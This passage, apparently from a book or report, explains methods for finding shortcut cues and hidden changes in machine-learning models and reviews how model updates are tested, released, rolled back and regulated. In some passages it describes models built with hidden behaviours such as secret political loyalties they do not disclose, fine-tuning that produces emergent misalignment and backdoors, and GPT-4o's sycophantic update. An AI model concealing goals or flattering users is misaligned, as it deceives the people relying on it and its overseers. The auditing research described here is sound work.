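Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that groups similar ones. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding scenery. It also led them to a cue the deep network used for aeroplanes, which they had missed when they inspected the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the preparation software had padded the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise the aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected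 the network's output.

The aeroplane case is good evidence that heatmaps can reveal a cue nobody suspects. Grouping heatmaps probably works best when a cue always appears in the same place, because the maps in a group must be similar. A cue such as weed, which can appear anywhere in the picture, would be harder to find this way.

### Concept methods

A heatmap marks a place in the picture without identifying what the model responds to there. If the highest scores fall on a patch of weed, the model might be using its texture, its brightness or the shadow it casts. *Concept methods* try to name the feature. In TCAV, an established concept method, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as pictures of weed, and the software measures how strongly the output depends on the matching pattern inside the network. The user therefore has to think of the concept first.

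Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated that step for sound. They trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In each of five training sets, one of these sounds always came with a second sound: applause with laughter, dogs with a clock, birds with wind, cars with a man speaking, or liquids with a woman speaking.

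To explain a classifier's answers, the researchers silenced 0.1-second pieces of each clip and recorded how the output changed. They kept the most important 10% of the clip and had six audio-language models describe it. A language model then condensed each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts. The researchers kept the concepts that this step produced for at least three of the six models.

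The researchers also tested the classifiers on clips without the companion sound to see which shortcuts they had learned. Performance fell significantly for four of the five. It fell most for liquids, from an average recall of 0.847 to 0.579 without the woman's voice. The dog classifier did about as well without the clock (0.797 against 0.791), so the test showed no sign of a shortcut there.

The final lists included three of the four learned shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking). For the fourth, wind, the list had only "continuous sound", and somebody would have had to listen to the clips to identify it. The published score of four out of five counts the wind as a failure, and the dog classifier as a success along with the three shortcuts.

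Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted a classifier without a planted shortcut as passing if its list included the intended sound, even if the list also included other sounds. The list for applause also contained "explosion", which was misidentified clapping, and "beep", which seems to have come from music cut short in editing. An auditor who didn't know the right answer would have had to investigate both.

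### Tracing an answer to its training examples

*Training-data attribution* looks for the examples behind a particular answer. The best-known method, which Koh and Liang adapted for machine learning in 2017, uses *influence functions*. They estimate how the loss on a test case would change if training had given slightly more weight to one example $z$:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

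Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The formula resembles the dot product that determines an update's side effects, because both depend on how much two cases use the same parameters.

Suppose the sonar model raises a false alarm over a rock among weed. The most influential examples would probably be mines among weed, and a reviewer might focus on the mines without noticing the weed. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem when they planted cues in images. Examples with the cue ranked higher when a model relied on it. But the researchers warn that checking whether the top examples belong to the same class as the test case, a common check on such rankings, can give false confidence in a model that uses a shortcut.

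### Whether explanations reveal cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, TCAV and influence functions on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. When the researchers knew what to look for, heatmaps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. None of the methods reliably exposed a cue that the user didn't know about.

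Heatmaps also gave false alarms. On the dog photographs, the researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Models that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the heatmap method, and models that did not scored between 0.73 and 0.81.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, showing that this kind of similarity measure is hard to interpret. In a test with artificial heatmaps, a perfect explanation scored 1.00 and pure noise scored 0.965. This weakens Adebayo and colleagues' evidence of both false alarms and missed cues.

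Their experiment with 200 people doesn't depend on the measure. About half of the participants had trained a model before. They looked at a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue were:

| Explanation shown | Participants not warned of possible cues | Participants warned |
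|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. Participants who saw influential training examples were hesitant about a clean classifier too, giving it a median rating of 3, so the examples did not help them tell the two models apart.

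Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain information that people overlook. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-generated images. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network relied on the cue. On new networks, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps, about 80% to 89% with influential examples and 71% to 74% with concepts, compared with 50% for guessing.

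So the explanations contained evidence of the cue, often in a form that people could not see. But to build the detector, the researchers had to train 100 networks on a cue they had chosen. The detector would help with unsuspected cues only if it could recognise cues it was not trained on.

### Sparse autoencoders

Influence functions explain an answer through the training data, and heatmaps through the input. *Sparse autoencoders* instead describe a network's internal activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network packs more patterns into its activations than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations $a$ from a few of them:

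$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. To interpret an entry, researchers read the inputs that activate it most strongly and give it a label. They can test the label with another intervention, this time inside the network, by adding the pattern to the activations or removing it and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

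Dictionary learning doesn't require anyone to suspect a feature beforehand, but a person or another language model has to examine and label the features it finds. A dictionary may have more than 100,000 entries, most of which describe things the designers want the model to know.

### Comparing the outputs of two versions

A team that updates often can reduce this work by looking only for what has changed since the last version. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this using only the two models' outputs. Both methods first send the models 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, and the software groups similar descriptions and turns each group into a claim, such as that the new version uses more tables. The other method passes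 the replies through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and finds the entries whose frequency has changed most. A language model then judges each claim on 500 new prompts.

Both methods found undocumented changes between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed the changes by counting. The share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

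They also compared a Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a kind of training that produces emergent misalignment. Both methods detected the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the test comparisons. Only the simpler method revealed that the copy's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. The methods detected only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption had never appeared in the replies to their prompts, so comparing those replies could not have revealed it.

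Rare behaviour is easy to miss for the same reason. If a fault occurs in one reply in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 prompts produce even one example is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

A fault that appears in one reply in ten thousand would still occur a thousand times a day in a service that sends ten million replies a day. Better prompts can raise the odds of finding it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, which the models do not disclose when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. It found behaviours learned from synthetic documents more easily than those learned from demonstrations.

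### Comparing activations

A change can leave traces in a model's activations before it appears in any reply. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a model and its fine-tuned copy 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations at each of the first five tokens:

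$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{new}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)$$

They then translated this average into the words it most resembles. They also scaled it up and added it to the model's activations, which made the model write text like its fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and with the scaled-up average added, the model answered a request for a joke with something about cakes.

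To test how informative the results were, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models and the details for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the general aim for 39%, even with 50 questions, and the details for 1%. One model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and the first agent identified this preference without asking any questions.

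These figures come from unusually easy cases. When every training example concerns the same subject, a network can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject on every input, and the method detects this shift. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, every agent's average grade was 2 or lower on a scale from 1 to 5. General training as a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that the strong traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning, whereas an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 combines many kinds of data.

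A *crosscoder* can separate several changes at once. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both versions together, so each entry $i$ in its dictionary has one pattern $d_i$ for the old version and another for the new. Their relative size indicates where the feature belongs:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{old}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both versions have the feature, and a value near 1 means that it is new. However, training favours shared features because they help to rebuild both sets of activations. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), ordinary crosscoders consistently miss the small changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

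Their remedy adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the versions, and lets only part of the dictionary predict that difference. They examined the three highest-ranked new features in each of ten fine-tuned models and found some that controlled the trained behaviour. The results matched those of Minder and colleagues' simpler method. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a more direct design, which trains the autoencoder on the difference alone.

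Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve a separate part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this method found more of the features that only one model had, but usually produced more false alarms. They consider the extra false alarms worth accepting in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many. A team that repeats the audit after every update would have to check the false alarms each time.

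They also suggest that such a comparison could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before its release, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. They used *persona vectors*, a 2025 method that finds a direction in a model's activations for a trait such as sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector to a Llama model's activations caused the model to flatter users. Yet among the 131,072 features in their dictionary, the closest match to that vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, where 1 means the same direction. Several features together might still represent the trait, but someone reading the features one at a time could easily overlook it.

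A team could instead directly measure whether an update had moved the model's activations along the sycophancy vector. That would be quick, but someone would first have to think of checking for sycophancy, just as an OpenAI employee had to think of checking for goblins.

### Keeping up with frequent updates

No current method lets us claim to know everything a model relies on. An intervention test supports a narrower claim, such as that adding weed to a particular set of 500 images raises the predicted probability of a mine by 81 percentage points on average. Methods that search for features without starting from a suspected one can find new features, but they cannot show that none remain. Most of their success rates were measured on features that researchers had planted, because nobody knows how many features a search has missed in an ordinary model.

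The computing need not delay an update. Researchers seldom publish how long their analyses take or what they cost, but the amount of data used gives a rough idea of the computing required. Minder and colleagues' averages require only 50,000 tokens from each version, whereas Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million, 4,000 times as many. Intervention tests on a stored set of edited images can run automatically on every version. The methods that need less computing could probably fit between Cursor's updates, which come every five hours, and a navy that updates every six days might also have time for a crosscoder.

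The human work of checking changes is harder to fit between updates. Suppose, for illustration, that each comparison produces ten possible changes and an engineer needs half an hour to check each one. That is five hours of checking per update, or less than an hour a day if the model is updated every six days. If it is updated every five hours, somebody would have to be checking changes day and night.

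The team could instead compare versions a week apart, which would also catch changes too gradual to show up between neighbouring versions. A verbal habit that grows by 2% with each update would double after 35 updates, or about a week at Cursor's pace. But users could encounter a fault for up to a week before anyone examined it, and the team would then have to work out which of the 35 updates had introduced it.

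## How updates are tested, released and withdrawn

Before releasing an update to everyone, a careful team tests it on a fixed set of cases, runs it alongside the old version without showing users its output, and then releases it to a small share of users. The team monitors the results and is ready to restore the earlier version. Each check exposes some unintended features and misses others. Regulators also differ over how much checking a model needs before its developers may change it.

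### What safety engineers can certify

Conventional safety engineering starts with a list of hazards. Engineers estimate how likely and severe each one is, write requirements that keep the risk acceptable, and verify that the finished product meets them. If the product contains ordinary software, they can trace each requirement to particular lines of code and sometimes prove that the code satisfies it.

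The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a trained model's only specification is its set of training examples, which never covers every possible input. Engineers can mathematically prove only narrow properties, such as that a small enough change to an image's pixels can't alter the answer, and the methods don't scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing.

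They can still certify much of the system around the model. A navy could verify, for example, that a drone surfaces when its battery runs low, whatever its sonar model outputs. It could not offer similar proof that the model recognises mines. The National Academies conclude that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because these components give too little weight to rare events.

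### Fixed test suites

A fixed test suite is a stored set of cases that every new version has to pass. The National Academies recommend dividing the intended environment into scenarios and setting a target accuracy for each one, so that good results on common cases can't hide failures on rare ones. They also recommend having a separate team collect the test data. If that team chose its own bay, it might collect data in which weed and mines aren't correlated, even if nobody on the team had thought about weed.

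A test suite can use edited images to expose a cue that somebody already suspects. It can also expose any cue that fails in at least one of its scenarios. It misses cues that work throughout the test data. It also misses behaviour that nobody thought to test, which is how GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed. A suite becomes less reliable with use, because a team that keeps choosing the highest-scoring versions will eventually choose some that scored well only by luck.

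Tools for testing machine learning systems have been slow to mature. Giray (2020) reviewed 141 studies in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* and found only prototypes, with weak experimental support. Five years later, the National Academies were still calling for better test data and better explanations to detect spurious correlations.

A team also has to decide in advance how it will act on each test result. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies such rules, and a trial of it on a sepsis model that was retrained ten times. Each version was tested on data from the same 4,067 patients. The software rejected any version that recognised less than 65% of the sepsis cases. It sent a version to clinicians for review if the figure was below 66%, or more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first version.

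Comparing every version with the first one prevents small losses from adding up. If each version only had to come within 1.5 points of the one before, ten updates could lose 15 points without failing a test. In the trial, the first version recognised 72.3% of cases. A later one, trained partly on data from a second hospital, recognised 70.2% and went to clinicians, although it was well above the 65% floor. Such a small fall may be due to chance. If 300 of the patients had sepsis, a fall of 2.1 points would mean about six fewer cases recognised.

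The software also approved a version whose false alarm rate had more than doubled, from 6.7% of patients without sepsis to 14.4%. The rule allowed up to 40%. That version recognised more sepsis cases (82.4%), so some hospitals might welcome it, but in others nurses might start to ignore the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues stress that their thresholds are only illustrations and that they were testing the decision software, not the sepsis model.

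### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false signal when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If it tests each version on different cases, the standard formula for the number of cases per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

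where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. With 0.95 and 0.94, $n$ is about 8,150. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, smaller falls require far more cases. The table gives some illustrations.

| Fall in accuracy | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1 point, in all traffic | about 8,150 |
| 0.1 points, in all traffic | about 750,000 |
| 1 point, only in a known group that makes up 2% of traffic | about 408,000, to obtain 8,150 from the group |
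| 1 point, only in an unknown group that makes up 2% of traffic | about 19 million |

If the team knows which group to check, it can label only that group's cases. Otherwise it sees only the overall accuracy, which falls by 0.02 points. An unintended feature often causes errors in a group that nobody has defined, such as mines on bare gravel, so the last row may be the most realistic. A feature that fails badly is easier to find. If accuracy in the 2% group fell from 95% to 50%, overall accuracy would drop by 0.9 points, and about 10,000 cases per version would be enough to detect the change.

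### Running unseen beside the old version

In *shadow running*, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but nobody sees its outputs or acts on them. This tests the new version on cases that the fixed suite lacks. It also requires far fewer labels, because both versions process the same cases.

Suppose the new version gets 2% of cases newly wrong and 1% newly right, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. The team can detect this by running both versions on the same set of about 2,350 cases. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree, and the cases where they agree cannot change the comparison. The team therefore needs to label only the disagreements, about 70 cases. That could make the test affordable for a navy that has to send divers to check each object.

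Shadow running is good at exposing changes in the features a model relies on. If the new sonar model had begun to rely on weed, its answers would differ from the old model's for mine-shaped objects on bare gravel. The comparison would not reveal the problem if both versions relied on weed, because they would give the same wrong answers.

Running a new version hidden from users also misses anything that depends on how people respond. It can't show whether users would give flattering replies a thumbs-up or whether a sepsis alarm would change treatment, because nobody reads the replies or hears the alarm. Coding agents are harder to test this way, since each step depends on the result of the one before. The hidden version would need its own copy of the programmer's files, and nobody would answer its questions.

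### Release to a small share of users

In the next stage, perhaps 5% of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Engineers call this a *canary release*. It can expose faults that users notice and dislike, including those in long conversations that no stored test contains.

Releasing an update to a small share of users first can reduce the number of bad replies sent after the team starts investigating a problem. Suppose a chatbot sends ten million replies a day and an update spoils one in 1,000 of them. One in ten of the affected users complains, and the team investigates after 100 complaints, which takes 1,000 bad replies however many people have the update. The team starts investigating after about two and a half hours if everyone has the update, or after two days if 5% of users have it. If withdrawing the update takes another day, users receive 10,000 more bad replies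 after a full release but only 500 more after the small one.

Releasing an update to a small share of requests limits the damage a faulty update can do, but it takes too long for a company that updates its model every five hours. A service with 10,000 requests an hour that sends 5% of them to the new version would need about nine hours to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94%, even if every request came with a correct label.

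Some faults will pass a trial of any length. Users may like the fault, as many did with GPT-4o, or be unable to see it, as with a security flaw in working code. Other faults appear only at full scale. If a navigation app's new advice sends 5% of drivers down a side road, the road stays clear, but it may jam when the app sends everyone there.

### Monitoring and rollback

After the full release, the team monitors the inputs, the outputs and, where it can get them, the correct answers. Changes in the inputs are the quickest to detect. Afdideh and colleagues compared 34 measurements between batches of patients from the same hospital and from a different one. Their drift score separated the two kinds of batch with an AUC of 0.82 when each batch had 25 patients, and 1.00 when it had 100 or more. At their chosen threshold, the score flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from the other hospital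 and raised no false alarms. But it covers only covariate shift, a change in the inputs, so it would miss concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answers.

Public records add little information because the US regulator's database of adverse events collects reports of individual incidents, which do not include a gradual loss of accuracy. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 reports on 823 devices and judged the system insufficient for assessing the safety of such devices.

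A *rollback* returns the service to an earlier version. It is quick only if the team has kept everything the earlier version needs, including its parameters, the code that prepares its inputs, its standing instructions and its alarm thresholds. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends that makers use versioning, release in stages where appropriate, and set rules beforehand for stopping or rolling back. Setting these rules beforehand makes a team less likely to talk itself into keeping a popular but faulty version.

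Rolling back to an earlier version works well for a fault that the latest update introduced, if somebody notices the fault. It can't remove a cue that the earlier version also uses. It also leaves behind the data that the faulty version produced, such as replies that keep mentioning goblins. The next model can pick up the habit if it is trained on that data, unless somebody filters those replies out. Users and programs that had adjusted to the new version have to adjust again.

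Sometimes there is no good version to return to. In the last round of the sepsis trial, the researchers corrupted both the labels and the measurements. The retrained model recognised only 42.8% of cases, so the software rejected it. A separate alarm signalled that the version in service was also failing on the same data. A real hospital in that position would have to switch the model off and rely on its staff, as the University of Michigan's hospital did in April 2020.

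### A fallback when the model is unsure

A system can also pass individual cases to a person instead of withdrawing the whole model. Suppose the sonar software sends a sailor every object to which it assigns a mine probability between 10% and 90%. In the gravel bay, these are the 23% of objects for which shape and weed suggest different answers. The model classifies 98.7% of the others correctly.

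In a new bay where weed grows at random, the software sends 50% of objects to the sailor. If she judges them all correctly, the combined error rate is 10%, compared with 50% for the model alone. The remaining errors are objects for which shape and weed are both misleading, and the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. The rise in the share of objects sent to the sailor, from 23% to 50%, is also a useful warning, because the crew can see it before a diver has checked any object.

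The fallback helps here because the model also learned to use shape. A fallback works worst for a model that relies entirely on one cue. A model that had learned to use only the weed, for example, would give every object either a 95% or a 5% chance of being a mine. It would never trigger the fallback in either bay, and in the second it would be wrong about half of the objects.

Separate software for detecting unfamiliar inputs can also miss them. The National Academies point out that deep networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the old ones only in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as something familiar. When a system does detect that it is uncertain, it can ask a person or gather more information itself. A car can slow down and move closer to an unclear object, and a drone could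 make another pass from a different angle.

### How small risks add up

A company that releases an update every five hours makes 144 releases in a 30-day month. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that all the checks miss, and that the updates are independent. The chance of at least one such fault in a month is

$$1 - 0.99^{144} \approx 76\%$$

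With one update a month at the same risk, it would be 11% in a whole year.

Independence is a strong assumption because successive updates share a reward signal and a test suite, and a weakness in either can let several faults through in a row. The average would still be 1.44 faults a month, but the faults would cluster, with more months without any. An update may also carry less risk when it changes little.

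To keep the monthly chance of a fault below 5%, the company would have to reduce the risk to about one in 2,800 per update. Showing with 95% confidence that it had done so would be even harder, because it would take about 8,400 updates in a row without a serious fault, which is nearly five years of releases. Somebody would also have to be sure that none of those updates had contained an undetected fault.

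Frequent testing also produces false signals. A comparison with a 5% error rate, split evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses, will show a loss for 2.5% of harmless updates, or three to four a month. The team can tighten the threshold, but it will then miss more real losses.

### The American rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. When a device needs to change, the maker generally has to apply again. To make retraining easier, the FDA now accepts a *predetermined change control plan* as part of an application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance, the plan should set out:

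- the changes the maker intends to make
- how it will develop, test and release them
- what effect it expects them to have

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that this authorisation does not allow a device to learn by itself, serve a new purpose or receive whatever new model its maker chooses.

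The retrained version of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Both targets applied to a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients. These checks should expose a large drop in performance in any tested subgroup, but not reliance on a cue that appears in the data from all the participating hospitals.

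Few AI medical devices authorised by the FDA have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found plans for 43 of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which used a different sample, gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%.

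Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, quotes the first group's view that low use of the plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that the reasons for it are not yet known. Only 72% of the plans had all four elements the group looked for. Afdideh and colleagues, in their survey of adaptation methods, cite audits that found makers persistently left out technical details outsiders would need to judge a change.

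### The European rules

Two articles of the EU's AI Act address systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires their makers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs through feedback loops. Article 43 requires a new assessment whenever a maker substantially modifies a high-risk system, but exempts changes that the maker defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition has to be.

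These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that these fixed dates replaced an earlier proposal to tie the delay to the European Commission's view of whether everything was ready.

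The transition could discourage updates. Modulos, a compliance company, explains that a high-risk system already on the market is exempt from the new requirements until its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A maker that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has a reason to leave a model unchanged even after it becomes stale.

Medical devices also fall under a separate law. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and that the cost often leads makers to sell a model that never changes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans like the American ones, and legislators were still negotiating the reform in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom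 works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but object that they cover only changes the maker can foresee. Drift is often hard to foresee, as the pandemic showed.

### Aviation and the Pentagon

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European and American authorities have so far concentrated on models that finish learning before certification and stay fixed in service, so the model on board is the one the engineers tested. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground, but must then show that the new version meets the requirements.

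The Pentagon, which the US administration now calls the Department of War, has moved towards faster updates. In a memo of 9 January 2026, it told its AI office to arrange with vendors to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). This target will be a main criterion in future purchases. The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. It also directs staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

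The target applies mainly to commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and not to specialised ones like Project AMMO's. Thirty days allows a good deal of testing if the department chooses to do it. A customer who waited that long would have avoided GPT-4o's sycophantic update, but not ChatGPT's goblin habit. Waiting would also not reveal faults that appear only in military work, because ordinary users would not expose them. The memo orders monthly reports on deployment speed, as well as measures of use and effect on missions, but no comparable count of the faults that updates introduce.

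### Locked and adaptive systems

The first reason to lock a model is that changing it may invalidate the evidence for its safety. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* notes that a hospital cannot assume that evidence for one version supports a modified one. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that a device that keeps learning could also drift from the version the FDA reviewed. A locked model gives researchers time to search for unintended features and users time to learn where it fails. After an accident, investigators can examine the same model that was in use.

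A locked model can also do harm by becoming out of date. Suppose 10,000 patients a year have a disease that a model screens for, and its sensitivity falls steadily by four points over the year (invented figures). A model locked for the whole year misses about 200 more patients than if it had kept its original sensitivity. With an update every three months that restores its sensitivity, it misses about 50 more. Suppose each update also has a 1% chance of a fault that makes the model miss a further 20% of cases for a month. The four updates then add about seven missed patients on average, far fewer than the 150 they prevent. Updating much more often would reverse the result, as the earlier formula with its harm term shows.

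A faulty update might lead to an investigation, but those 200 patients would not be listed in any regulator's database as the result of a missing update. Makers and regulators may therefore be more careful about harm from changing a model than about harm from leaving it alone. Locking a model also doesn't remove any unintended features it already has.

A fixed system can cope badly with change. The National Academies give the example of a drone trained by reinforcement learning that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions easily outperformed such drones, because what the drones had learned did not carry over to the altered track.

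The National Academies treat retraining as a requirement for systems that work in open environments, such as roads, because new vehicles, objects and diseases will appear even in the conditions they were designed for. They propose a loop in which the operators detect something new, collect examples for training and testing, retrain the model and adjust the rest of the system to match. A team can keep the deployed model fixed between rounds. How often the team can safely repeat the loop depends largely on how long it takes to collect and label new test cases, which for an underwater minefield means sending divers down again.
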